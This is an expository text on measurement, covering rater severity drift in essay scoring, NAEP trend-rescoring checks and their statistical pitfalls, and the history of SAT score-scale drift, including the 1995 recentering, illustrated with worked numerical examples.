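The raters seem perfectly stable, and the writers seem to have improved by half a logit. More second scoring would not correct the last row, because it only makes the estimated differences between A, B and C more precise. The same thing can happen from day to day. If Congdon and McQueen's seven analyses each set the average severity to zero, a day on which all 16 raters were stricter would look like a day of weaker writing.

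Within one season, if essays are randomly allocated so that those scored on Monday and on Friday are samples of the same cohort, a fall in the average score suggests that raters have become stricter. Uto's model relies on a similar assumption, since it draws all the writers' abilities from a single distribution. The assumption doesn't help with comparisons between years, because the programme is meant to measure differences between cohorts of pupils.

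Feedback based on these estimates has the same weakness, because it only compares raters with their colleagues. If the pool has become too lenient, a rater who still applies the original standard will look severe, and the table leader will ask that rater to score more leniently. Agreement statistics then improve as the group converges on the shifted standard. Only a reference from outside the current round of scoring, such as validity responses, can show whether the group's average severity has changed.

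### Stable raters as the reference

Some programmes use raters to link one administration to the next. *Adjusting for Rater Severity Over Time* (O'Neill, 1999) describes a method that treats returning raters much like anchor items. The psychometrician takes several raters whose severity is known from earlier administrations and checks whether their severities have changed relative to each other. If they haven't, the psychometrician holds their severities at the old values, which puts the new raters, the tasks and the writers on the old scale. If one or two raters have shifted relative to the others, the psychometrician treats them as new and uses the rest as the link.

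When few raters return, comparing them may not show whose severity changed. O'Neill imagines four returning raters, A, B, C and D. On the second occasion, A and C are more lenient relative to B and D than they were before, by about the same amount. A and C may have become more lenient, or B and D may have become stricter. The scores fit both explanations equally well, but the choice between them changes every reported result. O'Neill suggests checking the four raters' records and trusting those who have been steadier. It is better still to bring back enough steady raters that anyone whose severity changes stands out. An erratic rater can still be useful if they are consistent within each administration, but the programme should estimate their severity again each time.

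Returning raters may well all drift together, because they often go through the same training, under the same leaders, with the same new emphasis in the rubric. Their relative positions would then hold even though their severity had changed, which weakens the inference, which O'Neill considers reasonable, that stable relative positions mean unchanged severity. Bringing back more raters reduces the error from independent drift, but any drift they all share still goes into the scale in full. If raters drift independently with a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, the link has an error of about 0.1 with four raters and 0.05 with 16.

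A rater's past stability is also a poor guide to the future. McKinley and Boulet (2004) followed raters of a clinical skills test over three months and found that some drifted significantly, even in a group selected as stable. Harik and colleagues (2009), also studying a clinical skills test, found that adjustments based on earlier severity estimates worked for a month or two. After as little as five or six months, the adjustments were ineffective and sometimes made scores worse. Most large tests take place only once a year. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers a large group of raters in a national writing examination from 2002 to 2014. It reports that individual raters' characteristics were not stable and were difficult, although not impossible, to predict from one administration to the next.

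Raters' records can be misleading if each year's severity estimates were relative to that year's pool. Suppose the pool becomes 0.1 logits more lenient each year for five years. Raters who drift with it will have flat records and look like ideal anchors. A rater who has kept to the original standard will seem to have become half a logit more severe, so the programme will drop that rater as an anchor, even though their ratings could have shown how far the scale had moved.

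## Rescoring last year's essays, and what happens to equating without it

To measure drift that all its raters share, a programme can have this year's raters score some of last year's essays. This is called *trend rescoring*. However, the result depends on which old essays the programme picks, and the usual analyses can show drift where there is none.

### NAEP's trend rescoring

NAEP repeats some questions from one assessment to the next. According to NCES's *NAEP Scoring*, staff document how they first scored each question so that later teams can train and score the same way. Raters then rescore a sample of the earlier responses as a check. In 2020, for example, they rescored 1,000 responses from 2012 to each of three reading questions for nine-year-olds, according to NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*.

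Donoghue and Sgammato describe NAEP's method of drawing these samples as similar to a mixed design, in which half the sample contains equal numbers from each score level and the other half follows the original distribution of scores. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) explains why a programme might want extra responses from the rarer levels. If only 2% of pupils earned the top score last time, a random sample of 200 would contain about four top responses. If pupils then improve and many more earn the top score, four old responses are too few to show whether raters still award it on the same basis.

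NAEP raters work from scanned responses on an electronic system, according to NCES, so an old response can look the same as a new one. A fair comparison also requires that raters don't see the old score. Ideally, they also shouldn't know which responses are old, for the same reason that programmes don't label validity responses.

The tolerance appears in NCES's *Reliability Statistics for Items Rescored for Current-Year Rater Consistency*. Staff compare the rate of exact agreement between the old and new scores with the rate at which two raters agreed in the earlier year. For questions with two or three score levels, the two rates should be within 8 percentage points of each other, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, should be above 0.7. For questions with four to six levels, the rates should be within 10 points and kappa should be above 0.6.

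Measuring against the earlier year's agreement makes sense because some questions are much harder to score than others. NCES expects nearly 100% agreement on a simple two-level mathematics question but accepts 60% on a complex six-level writing task. In the 2020 rescoring, agreement was 77% on a question with five levels, and 93% and 83% on two questions with four. The kappas were 0.66, 0.86 and 0.69, all above the threshold. The agreement rates include responses that raters had coded as blank, off-task or illegible, which are usually easy to agree on. The kappas exclude them. About 100 of the 1,000 responses to the five-level question had these codes. If raters agreed on all of them, agreement on the remaining answers was about 74%.

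Like the Massachusetts standard, NAEP's tolerance can miss a shift in one direction. Suppose raters in the earlier year agreed with each other on 80% of responses to a five-level question, and this year's raters score 20% of the old responses one point higher than before and 5% one point lower. The new scores match the old ones on 75% of responses, which is within the 10-point tolerance, but the average score has risen by 0.15 points. A programme measuring a trend therefore also has to compare the average scores.

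Trend rescoring also requires that the question and the scoring procedure stay the same. NCES gives no cross-year agreement figures for the 2008 arts assessment because scoring procedures had changed. It also gives none for the 2011 writing assessment, which pupils took on computer for the first time.

### What follows a failure

When agreement is below the threshold, NAEP staff investigate the cause. If scoring is still under way, supervisors can retrain the raters and have them rescore the affected responses. Oversampling the rare score levels helps supervisors see which part of the rubric raters are misapplying.

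If the problem remains, psychometricians can treat the question as a different question in each year, as Donoghue and Sgammato explain. Pupils' answers still count towards this year's results, but the question no longer links those results to the old scale. In the most extreme cases, psychometricians drop the question from this year's scoring. NCES's *Treatment of Items in NAEP Assessments* says that NAEP staff rarely delete questions from the scales, and the reasons it gives concern questions that do not fit the statistical model, such as one that stronger pupils get wrong more often than weaker pupils.

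Both remedies shorten the link between years. A programme that applies them question by question can still miss a small drift that affects every question. If raters are 0.05 points too lenient on each of ten essay questions, all ten might pass their individual checks, and the whole 0.05 would enter the scale. Pooling the rescoring results across questions makes such a drift easier to detect.

### How the choice of old responses can imitate drift

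The simplest analysis subtracts the old average from the new one and tests whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Donoghue and Sgammato show how badly this can go wrong with three small data sets. Each has 100 old responses to a question scored 1 or 2, and the new raters behave identically in all three. They give a 2 to half of the responses that originally got a 1, and to half of those that originally got a 2. Only the mix of old scores in the sample differs:

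| Old responses in the sample | Old average | New average | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 scored 1, 50 scored 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | None |
| 10 scored 1, 90 scored 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 more severe |
| 80 scored 1, 20 scored 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 more lenient |

The differences in the last two rows are far too large to attribute to chance. Their *t* statistics (the difference divided by its standard error) have absolute values of 6.83 and 4.66, and values above about 2 usually count as significant.

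The labels in the published table are the wrong way round, with the original scores in the columns and the new scores in the rows. If those labels were right, all three samples would contain fifty 1s and fifty 2s, and the raters would behave differently in each, which contradicts the table's caption and the argument in the text. Swapping the labels, as in the table above, removes the contradiction and matches the layout that McClellan and colleagues use. It also reverses the direction of the apparent drift, so that the sample dominated by 2s makes the new raters look severe rather than lenient.

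The raters in this example score essentially at random, but the same thing happens to a lesser degree with competent raters. Part of every original score is luck, so responses that scored high or low the first time tend to move towards the mean when rescored, as extreme severity estimates do. In a random sample these movements cancel out. If the programme deliberately adds low-scoring responses, more scores will go up than down, and the new raters will look lenient.

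McClellan and colleagues give a more realistic example. On a question scored 0 or 1, 80% of responses originally get a 1. A second rater confirms 90% of the 1s and 60% of the 0s, and raters in the later year do exactly the same, so there is no drift. The first three rows below are their cases, and the last two apply the same rates to a mixed sample and to one with equal numbers of each score:

| Share of old 1s in the sample | Exact agreement | Kappa | Apparent change in average |
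|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in the original year | 84% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 87% | 0.41 | −0.05 |
| 70% | 81% | 0.53 | +0.05 |
| 65%, mixed | 79.5% | 0.53 | +0.075 |
| 50%, equal numbers | 75% | 0.50 | +0.15 |

With equal numbers of each score, agreement is 9 points below the original 84%, so the question would fail NAEP's 8-point tolerance even though the scoring had not changed. The mixed sample would pass, but the choice of responses alone would lower agreement by more than half the tolerance. That choice would also make the raters look 0.075 points too lenient, so a real shift of the same size towards severity would look like no change.

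Kappa corrects for how common each score is, but in most of the cases that McClellan and colleagues computed, it still fell when the sample's mix of scores differed from the original. They warn that a programme could respond to the drop with expensive retraining or rescoring that it doesn't need. The same distortion affects quadratic weighted kappa, so they advise against using either statistic to judge a rescoring study.

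Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, had already shown the distortion in exact agreement and in the *t* statistic. They trace it to the usual tests' wrong assumption that both the old and the new scores are random outcomes of sampling. In a rescoring study, the programme decides in advance how many responses to take at each old score, so only the new scores can vary. Their results also apply when scoring software does either round of scoring.

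### Comparing within each original score

The rates at which raters confirm a 1 or a 0 stay the same in every row of the last table. That suggests a better analysis, which Donoghue and Eckerly proposed in 2024 and Donoghue and Sgammato develop. It relies on the second scores that programmes already collect in the original year to check agreement. The steps are:

1. Take the responses that the first rater in the original year scored at a particular level, such as 1.
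2. Find the average score that a second rater gave to such responses in the same year.
3. Find the average score that this year's raters give to rescored responses with the same original score.
4. Subtract the first average from the second. Any difference beyond chance is drift at that level.
5. Repeat for every other level, then combine the results.

The luck in the first rater's score now affects both sides of the comparison equally, so it cancels. The version that performed best weights each level by how common it was in the original year:

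*E = sum of (weight × difference) ÷ √(sum of (weight² × squared standard error of the difference))*

If scoring has not changed, *E* roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above about 2 or below about −2 is evidence of drift.

Suppose raters in the question above have become more lenient, and now give a 1 to 94% of the old 1s instead of 90%, and to 50% of the old 0s instead of 40%. The weighted difference is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.052. If the programme rescored 500 responses at each level, and had 1,000 second scores from the original year in the usual proportions, the standard error would be about 0.015. *E* would be about 3.6, which is clear evidence of drift. Simply comparing averages on the same sample would have given a drift of 0.22, because that adds the effect of the sampling to the real change.

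Two simpler alternatives each have a drawback. A programme can reweight the rescored responses to match the original distribution. Donoghue and colleagues find that this gives agreement rates and *t* statistics the right expected values, but doesn't guarantee that the usual significance tests are valid. The programme can instead use the odds ratio, which for a two-level question is the odds that an old 1 gets a 1 again, divided by the odds that an old 0 gets a 1. McClellan and colleagues prove that the choice of sample does not affect this ratio, and in their example it is 13.5 for every mix of scores. But the odds ratio measures association, not agreement. If this year's raters gave a 1 to 95% of the old 1s and 58% of the old 0s, they would be much more lenient than last year's, yet the odds ratio would still be about 13.5.

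Donoghue and Sgammato tested the methods in a simulation. They varied the number of rescored responses (50 to 1,000), the number of score levels (two to five), how the sample was drawn, the difficulty of the question, and how sharply raters distinguished good answers from poor ones. They ran each of the 78,750 combinations 1,000 times.

When scoring had not changed, the ordinary paired *t*-test had an acceptable false alarm rate only when the sample followed the original score distribution. It raised far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of essays at each score level, and generally too many with the mixed design. Comparing within each original score kept the average false alarm rate between 1% and 2% under all three designs, below the usual 5% limit. When scoring had changed, the weighted version detected the change in 79% of cases on average. A variant that uses only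 the order of the scores, and so doesn't assume that the step from 1 to 2 equals the step from 3 to 4, detected it in 78%.

The detection rate looks less impressive given how large the simulated changes were. The smallest nonzero shift in severity was half a standard deviation of response quality, which moves the average score on a typical five-level question in the simulation by about half a point. Many programmes care about drifts a fifth of that size. Suppose that scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 among responses with the same original score, that the sample roughly follows the original distribution, and that there are as many original second scores as rescored responses. A programme would then detect a drift of 0.1 points about 38% of the time with 200 of each, and about 96% of the time with 1,000 of each, which is the number of responses NAEP rescored for each of its 2020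 reading questions.

### How drift gets into equating

A programme that skips trend rescoring can build its raters' drift into the score scale. Suppose that a test has two essay questions. One is an anchor item that appears in both years, and the other is new each year:

| | Year 1 average | Year 2 average |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor essay | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Other essay | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The anchor question has not changed, so a psychometrician who equates in the usual way will conclude that the second group writes better by 0.2 points. Scores on the other essay also rose by 0.2, as they would if better writers answered an equally hard question. The psychometrician therefore makes no adjustment for difficulty, and the programme reports an improvement of 0.2.

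Now the programme has this year's raters score a representative sample of last year's anchor essays. Last year's raters gave these essays an average of 3.0, but this year's raters give them 3.2. The whole rise on the anchor therefore comes from the raters. If they were equally lenient on the other essay, the pupils have not improved. If this year's raters had instead given the old essays an average of 3.05, 0.05 of the rise would have come from the raters and 0.15 from better writing.

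A badly analysed rescoring study could do as much damage as having no study at all. In the pass-or-fail example, a sample with equal numbers of each score made unchanged raters look 0.15 points too lenient. A programme that adjusted scores for this apparent leniency would report that the pass rate on that question had fallen by 15 percentage points, although the pupils had not changed either.

Tate (1999), in *A cautionary note on IRT-based linking of tests with polytomous items*, argues that the linking methods developed for multiple-choice questions need modifying when raters' severity can vary between years. The usual method in item response theory assumes that an anchor item is equally difficult in both years, but an essay question's difficulty depends partly on the raters. The correction is to have this year's raters rescore last year's essays. Because last year's pupils already have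 places on the old scale, the psychometrician can use the new scores to estimate, on that scale, how difficult the question is under this year's raters. This estimate replaces the old one when linking this year's results.

Tate also allows for changes in how sharply raters discriminate between good and poor work. Suppose this year's raters give a 3 to many essays that used to get a 2 or a 4. The average score might stay the same, but strong writers would score lower and weak writers higher, and adding or subtracting a constant would not correct this. The correction requires a new discrimination value for the question in the model, as well as a new difficulty.

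### Using multiple-choice questions as the anchor

Many tests combine essays with multiple-choice questions, and a programme can use the multiple-choice questions alone as anchors, since raters don't influence them. Suppose the new group does as well as the old one on the multiple-choice anchor but averages 0.2 points more on the essay. The psychometrician will conclude that the groups are equally able and this year's form is easier, and will subtract the 0.2. The real cause may be lenient raters rather than an easier question, but the correction is the same, so equating this way removes the effect of leniency without anyone measuring it.

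Equating corrects for leniency only if it affects everyone alike. Suppose instead half the essays go to a team that is 0.4 points too lenient, and the other half to raters who have not changed. The average again rises by 0.2, and equating subtracts 0.2 from every score. Pupils whose essays went to the lenient team still gain 0.2 points, and the others lose 0.2.

The method also assumes that groups who are equally good at the multiple-choice questions are equally good at writing. If a state's schools start setting an essay every week, pupils may write better without doing any better on questions about grammar or reading. Their essays improve by 0.2 points, their multiple-choice scores stay the same, and the psychometrician subtracts the real improvement as if it were an easier test. A comparison of the three methods shows the difference:

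| What really happened | Essay anchor without rescoring | Essay anchor with rescoring | Multiple-choice anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters became 0.2 more lenient | +0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pupils improved by 0.2 in writing only | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| Pupils improved in both, by 0.2 in writing | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The figures are the changes in essay performance that the programme would report. The multiple-choice anchor gives the correct figure in the first and last rows, which may be good enough if the programme wants a general measure of English and the essay is a small part of it. This anchor is a poor choice if the programme wants to know whether pupils' writing has changed, because the essay then provides no evidence of that. It also goes against Kolen's advice that an anchor should be a miniature of the whole test.

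Rescoring gives the right answer in all three rows, but only if raters treat the old essays as they treat the new ones. They may not if they recognise the old essays, for example because the essays mention events from the previous year. If raters rescore all the old essays in the first week and then become more lenient, the programme will correct for too little of their leniency. Spreading the old essays through the whole scoring season avoids this.

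### Evidence from a state test and a simulation

In *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, Yen, Ochieng and colleagues applied Tate's approach to a statewide reading and writing test in grades 4, 6 and 8. They used samples of about 1,200 pupils from the first year and 2,000 from the second. After the first-year test was rescored, they linked the two years with and without an adjustment for the raters.

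On the writing test, the adjustment significantly changed the estimated properties of the questions. It also changed the curve that relates pupils' ability to their expected total score, and therefore how pupils were classified into proficiency levels. The raters were not consistently more severe or more lenient across grades and subjects, so a standard correction would have made some results worse. A programme would need to measure the drift separately for each test and each year. Yen and colleagues conclude that the scores were misleading without an adjustment.

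The writing test was especially exposed to rater drift because it had only one essay, alongside 32 to 40 multiple-choice questions, depending on the grade. The essay score was the sum of two raters' scores, each from 0 to 5. If each multiple-choice question was worth one point, the essay supplied 20% to 24% of the total. The reading test drew a similar share, 23% to 26%, from its constructed responses, but it spread them over 12 to 16 short answers, where drifts in opposite directions can partly cancel. They can't cancel this way on a single essay. If both raters become 0.25 points more lenient, every pupil's total rises by half a point.

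These results are less reassuring than those of Measurement Inc., whose multi-state programme drifted by less than one scaled score point in total. Both sets of results can be right, because the two programmes had different tests and raters, and even a small change in scores can move pupils near a boundary from one proficiency level to another.

Boyer (2018), in *Examining the Effects of Changes in Automated Rater Bias and Variability*, used a simulation, in which the true answer is known, to study how rater error affects equating. The study focused on automated raters, but the equating problem is the same for human raters. It compared error-free raters with human raters and two kinds of automated rater, one whose random error stayed constant and one whose error fell. Changes in the raters' bias and variability made total scores less comparable between forms, especially near the top and bottom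 of the scale. The effects were larger when raters were more variable and, in general, when the equating used more constructed responses.

One likely reason the effect is larger at the extremes is that errors there can only go one way. Suppose that raters score 10% of essays a point too high and 10% a point too low. For an essay that deserves a 3, the errors cancel. An essay that deserves a 6 on a six-point scale cannot score any higher, so it averages 5.9. If both error rates fall to 5%, the same essay averages 5.95, and the best writers appear to have improved. More consistent scoring can therefore disturb a scale slightly, even when raters' severity on ordinary essays has not changed.

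Boyer's preliminary findings weigh against keeping the old, less accurate raters for the sake of comparability. Consistently high variability harmed comparability slightly more than reducing bias and variability did. Linking the forms through anchor items preserved comparability slightly better than having one group take both forms. These results apply only to the conditions that Boyer simulated.

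Even a well-run rescoring study leaves some error, which passes into the reported trend. With 1,000 rescored responses and 1,000 original second scores, the standard error in the earlier calculation was about 0.027 points. If a programme compares each year's raters only with the previous year's, each comparison adds a new error of this size, and after ten years the total correction has a standard error of about 0.085 points. If its raters rescore first-year essays every year instead, the standard error stays at about 0.027 points, but this is possible only while the programme keeps using the same essay question.

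## The SAT scale from 1941 to 1995: a long chain of equatings

Equating errors add up as rescoring errors do, and a programme that writes several forms a year soon has a long chain of equatings. The SAT, the College Board's admissions test for American colleges, kept one scale for more than fifty years. Accumulated equating error and a large change in who took the test both caused problems for the scale. Rater drift did not affect it, because the verbal and mathematics sections contained no essays.

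### A scale fixed in 1941

When the SAT began in 1926, staff reset its scale every year so that each June's candidates averaged 500 with a standard deviation of 100. A score showed only how a candidate compared with others at the same sitting. Dorans (2002), in *The Recentering of SAT Scales and Its Effects on Score Distributions*, recounts that few people minded this while there was one sitting a year. In 1938 the test was given twice, in April and June, and staff set the average to 500 for both groups although they were not equally able. If the June group was weaker by a fifth of a standard deviation, the same performance would have earned 20 points more in June.

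By 1940 the unfairness was clear. Staff set the verbal average to 500 for the last time in April 1941, for a group of 10,654 candidates. They used anchor items to link the June form to the April one, and for the next 54 years staff linked every new verbal form to the same scale.

The mathematics scale dates from April 1942 and had a weaker basis than the verbal scale. Staff matched the mathematics scores to the verbal scores from the same sitting, which were already on the 1941 scale. Dorans points out that a link between two different subjects depends on whose data are used, and would differ for men and women. From June 1942, staff equated mathematics forms to one another with anchor items.

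### Falling averages and the advice to keep the scale

Because the scale stayed fixed, the averages could now move:

| | Verbal average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 501 | 502 |
| 1951–52 | 476 | 494 |
| 1961–62 | 474 | 495 |
| About 1980 | about 425 | about 470 |
| 1990 | 424 | 476 |

In 1941 most candidates were applying to the Ivy League and other prestigious eastern colleges. Over the next twenty years the College Board grew from 44 member colleges to 350, many of them in the South and West. Scholarships and the GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education, also brought in new kinds of students. By the late 1950s the College Board was worried enough to commission studies under the statistician S. S. Wilks.

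In a 1961 report, Wilks advised the College Board to freeze the existing scale as firmly as it could rather than choose a new reference group, and to publish more information about how various groups of candidates performed. As Dorans paraphrases the reasoning, any reference group eventually loses its meaning, and people who use the scores will resent a change. The advice was reasonable at the time, because the averages were only about 20 points apart and not far below 500.

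The well-known decline in average scores came soon afterwards. Matthews (1976) reports in *The Decline and Fall of the SAT Scores* that the verbal average fell from 476 in 1962–63 to 434 in 1974–75, and the mathematics average from 502 to 472. In *Student Change, Program Change*, Turnbull (1985) attributes the decline of the 1960s largely to a change in who took the test, as more teenagers with weaker skills stayed in education. Studies in the 1970s found no comparable change in the candidates to explain the later part of the decline.

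By 1990 the average verbal and mathematics scores were about 50 points apart, which made individual scores easy to misread. A student with 450 in both subjects seemed equally good at them, but was above average in verbal and below average in mathematics.

### Running out of room at the top

The verbal scale also stopped measuring the best candidates properly. On many forms, even a perfect paper equated to only 760, 770 or 780. One likely reason is that a test designed for candidates who average 425 has too few very hard questions to identify someone at 800.

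The College Board's policy was to give every perfect paper an 800 anyway. Omitting one question out of 85 could then lower a candidate's score by 30 or 40 points. If the scale's 600 points were spread evenly over the questions, each would be worth about 7.

Staff tried to close the gap by stretching the top of the scale, and Dorans describes two methods. When a perfect paper equated to 770, one method added 10 points to scores from about 700, 20 points to scores in the 730s and 740s, and 30 points above that. The results looked smooth, but a candidate whose performance equated to 740 received 760, while an equally good candidate on a form that reached 800 without stretching received 740. The other method raised 770 to 800, 760 to 780 and 750 to 760, and left lower scores alone. It kept scores more comparable but left visible gaps between reported scores. Only about 1% of candidates scored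 above 690, but comparisons among them were some of the most important for selective colleges.

### How errors build up along a chain

Suppose each equating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each form links only to the one before it. The errors partly cancel, so the typical error after 100 links is

*√(100 × 1²) = 10 points*

Now suppose instead that each equating makes scores 0.1 points too high. These errors never cancel, and the total is

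*100 × 0.1 = 10 points*

The two totals are equal at 100 links, but they grow at different rates:

| Links in the chain | Random error, 1 point per link | Constant bias, 0.1 points per link |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | about 5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | about 10 | 10 |
| 400 | about 20 | 40 |

The random error may go in either direction, and about one chain in three will end up further off than the figure in the table. The bias always goes in the same direction, and a bias of 0.1 points is far too small to notice in a single equating whose random error is 1 point.

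Random equating errors accumulate from link to link, in what statisticians call a random walk. If the scale is 6 points too high after 50 links, the next error is as likely to raise it as to lower it, so the best forecast is that it will stay 6 points too high. Dorans and Haberman (2011), in *Sources of Score Scale Inconsistency*, warn that this accumulation can produce substantial drift even when samples are large and the forms are nearly identical in difficulty.

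Guo (2010) finds in *Accumulative Equating Error after a Chain of Linear Equatings* that after many equatings, the accumulated error can be large enough to matter, even compared with the standard error of measurement, the ordinary uncertainty in one candidate's score. Equating error matters more for trends because it doesn't average out over candidates. Guo also derives a formula that updates the accumulated error after each equating from stored summary statistics, so a programme can track it without the original data.

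### Linking each form to several older ones

A programme can slow the drift by linking each new form to several earlier forms and averaging the results. Suppose each form links to the four before it, and the four links have independent errors of 1 point. Averaging halves the error at each step, and the average link reaches back two and a half forms instead of one. After 100 forms the typical error is about 2 points rather than 10.

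The benefit is smaller in practice, because a programme usually has to divide its candidates among the anchors. If that doubled the error of each link, the total after 100 forms would be about 4 points, still less than half the error of the single chain.

*Multiple Linking in Equating and Random Scale Drift* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2011) tested the idea on data from 44 SAT administrations. When each form had only one link, the score conversions moved further from the official ones with each equating, much as a random walk would. *A Comparison of Raw-to-Scale Conversion Consistency Between Single- and Multiple-Linking* (Liu, Guo and Dorans, 2014) also found that several links gave more consistent conversions than one, and recommends using several whenever possible.

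Extra links also let a programme check its equating. *Multiple Link Forms* (2014) explains that linking form A directly to form C should give the same result, apart from chance differences, as linking them through form B. *Testing for differences in chain equating* (Battauz, 2022) describes a related check by Puhan (2009), who ran two parallel chains to see whether their results differed by more than a set threshold.

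Short loops are a poor way to detect a constant bias. If every link adds 0.1 points, the route from A to C through B adds 0.2 and the direct route adds 0.1. The two routes differ by only 0.1, while the combined random error from the three links would typically be about 1.7 points. To detect the bias, a programme needs a loop that spans many years.

### Comparing old forms directly with new ones

Most drift studies create such a loop. Researchers equate an old form directly to a recent one and compare the new conversion with the one originally used to score candidates. The direct route has one equating where the official route had several, so a large difference suggests that the scale has moved.

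Wilks had asked for research of this kind in 1961. Stewart (1966), in *The Stability of the SAT-Verbal Score Scale*, found that the verbal scale held steady from 1953 to 1963 but probably shifted between 1948 and 1953. A candidate who scored about 500 in 1963 might have been as able as one who scored 465 to 480 in 1948. Limitations in the method ruled out any conclusion about the early 1940s, so nobody could say how well the scale still matched the 1941 group.

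Modu and Stern (1975), in *The Stability of the SAT Score Scale*, equated forms from 1963 and 1966 directly to a 1973 form, using the same procedures as the official equatings. Under these direct conversions, the December 1973 candidates would have scored an average of 14 points lower in verbal and 17 lower in mathematics than they did on the official scale. The official scale had therefore drifted upward, giving higher scores for the same performance, while average scores were falling. By Matthews's figures, the averages fell 32 points in verbal and 22 in mathematics between 1962–63 and 1973–74. If the drift applied in full to those averages, the real declines were about 46 and 39 points.

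Modu and Stern could not explain the discrepancy. The old questions may have aged, which would make this kind of study misleading. If a word common in 1963 had become rare by 1973, the old form would be harder for later candidates than it had been for the original ones, and the newer scale would appear to give scores that were too high. Dated vocabulary can't easily explain the shift in mathematics, but changes in what schools taught might have had a similar effect.

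Later studies found smaller or less consistent drift. Liu, Curley and Low (2009), in *A Scale Drift Study*, gave forms from 1994 and 2001 to candidates in 2005 and equated one to the other. The verbal scale had drifted up and the mathematics scale down, by similar amounts. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The Stability of the Score Scales for the SAT Reasoning Test*, gave a 2005 form alongside a 2010 form. Reading and mathematics had drifted up by at most 5 points on average, which accumulated random error could explain. Writing had drifted up by 11 points, possibly for another reason. The SAT reports scores in tens, so even a drift of 5 points changes about half of all reported scores by 10.

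*Consistency of SAT I Reasoning Test Score Conversions* (Haberman, Guo and colleagues, 2008) examined the official conversions from April 1995 to December 2003 without giving any old form again. If a programme builds all its forms to the same difficulty, a given number of correct answers should earn about the same score each time. The conversions were very stable, except at the extremes, but this shows a stable scale only if the forms were equally hard. Average scores also rose and fell with the time of year, because different kinds of students take the test in different months. Anchor methods work best when the two groups are similar, which is a reason to include a form from the same month of an earlier year among the links.

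None of the measured drifts is large enough to explain why the verbal average had fallen to 76 points below 500 by 1990. The shifts that Stewart and that Modu and Stern found would have raised scores and so hidden part of the decline.

### Choosing a new reference group

Even perfect equating would have left candidates on a scale defined by a small, select group from 1941. An opinion piece in Education Week (1990) argued that averages 24 and 76 points below "the cream of 1941" meant very little on a 600-point scale. Many people didn't know about this comparison. According to Dorans, who helped design the new scale at ETS, many thought the two averages still added up to 1000, when the total was about 900.

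In April 1995 the College Board replaced the old scale in a process called *recentering*. The new standard was the 1990 Reference Group, about 1,052,000 students who finished high school in 1990 and last took the SAT in one of their final two years there. They had taken 35 editions of the test between October 1988 and June 1990. The statisticians worked in four steps:

1. They undid the artificial scores at both ends. A perfect paper got the score its form's conversion implied, even if that was 770, and weak papers could score below 200.
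2. They combined the scores from all 35 editions and fitted a smooth curve, because each edition could produce only certain scores and the raw distribution was full of spikes.
3. For each old score, they found the proportion of the group below it and the point on a normal curve with the same proportion below. This gave a value *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below the average.
4. They calculated the new score as 500 + 110 × *z*.

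For example, 75% of the group scored below 500 in verbal. On a normal curve, that corresponds to a *z* of about 0.67, so the new score is about 574, or 570 after rounding.

The standard deviation was set at 110 so that about two raw scores on each form would reach 800. With 100, typically only one would have reached it, and perhaps none on a slightly easy form. With 120, three or more would have reached it.

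Some sample conversions are:

| Share of the 1990 group at or above | Verbal, old → new | Mathematics, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 690 → 760 | 750 → 750 |
| 10% | 570 → 640 | 650 → 640 |
| 25% | 500 → 570 | 560 → 570 |
| 50% | 420 → 500 | 470 → 500 |
| 75% | 340 → 420 | 380 → 430 |
| 90% | 280 → 360 | 310 → 360 |

Verbal scores rose by 70 or 80 points across almost the whole scale. Mathematics scores rose in the lower middle, changed little between about 600 and 750, and fell at the very bottom, because the old mathematics distribution was lopsided.

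The change kept candidates in the same order apart from new or broken ties, but it altered how people compared the two subjects. On the old scale, the median woman scored 410 in verbal and 450 in mathematics, so women seemed better at mathematics. On the new scale, the same answers gave her 500 in verbal and 480 in mathematics, so women seemed better at verbal. Scores in different subjects can be compared only relative to a reference group, and that group had changed.

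### Did recentering hide the decline?

Critics thought the College Board was disguising poor performance. The Center for Education Reform (2002), a campaign group, complained that the Board had moved the average to 500 instead of accepting students' performance "wherever it should fall". *SAT recentering defines down success* (1995), an opinion piece in the student newspaper The Dartmouth, argued that the change would confuse comparisons between generations, even with conversion charts, and leave fewer possible scores for distinguishing among above-average students.

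The complaint about fewer scores is arithmetically correct, since the top quarter of verbal candidates now had 24 possible scores instead of the previous 31, which ran from 500 to 800. But little real information was lost, because some of the old top scores were out of reach on many forms or resulted from stretching.

The College Board answered the complaint about generations with conversion tables, which it had promised from the start, according to The Dartmouth's *New SAT will raise scores 98 points* (1994). Some of the 13 tables were for converting averages, because the mathematics conversion isn't a straight line and a table for individual scores would give the wrong result for a group. Anyone who looked up the 1990 verbal average would find that the conversion alone had raised it to about 500. People who used the tables could therefore still see the decline.

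Many people would not use them, and the College Board made confusion more likely by keeping the familiar range of 200 to 800. Dorans acknowledges the measurement principle that a scale should get new numbers when its meaning changes significantly, and some colleagues thought the College Board should not have compromised on it. The College Board added an "R" to the new scores until 2001 as a warning. It has since reset its scales for a redesigned SAT, using a study from December 2014, according to its *Scaling for the SAT Suite of Assessments* (2017).

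Recentering dealt with an outdated reference group, which is a different problem from scale drift. Drift means that the same performance earns different scores in different years. A reference group can become outdated even without drift, as the candidates change and comparison with the original group becomes less useful. Recentering did not reveal or repair past drift, because the statisticians took the existing conversions of the 35 editions as given.

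The conversion tables have the same limitation, since they turn an old verbal score of 500 into 570 whether the candidate earned it in 1963 or 1990. If Modu and Stern measured the drift correctly, and the scale did not move again before 1990, a verbal 500 from 1963 was equivalent to about 514 on the later scale and should convert to about 580. Programmes that calibrate each new AI judge to the previous one would have the same problem, because a table that converts the newest judge's scores to its predecessor's scale cannot remove errors that the predecessor had already inherited.

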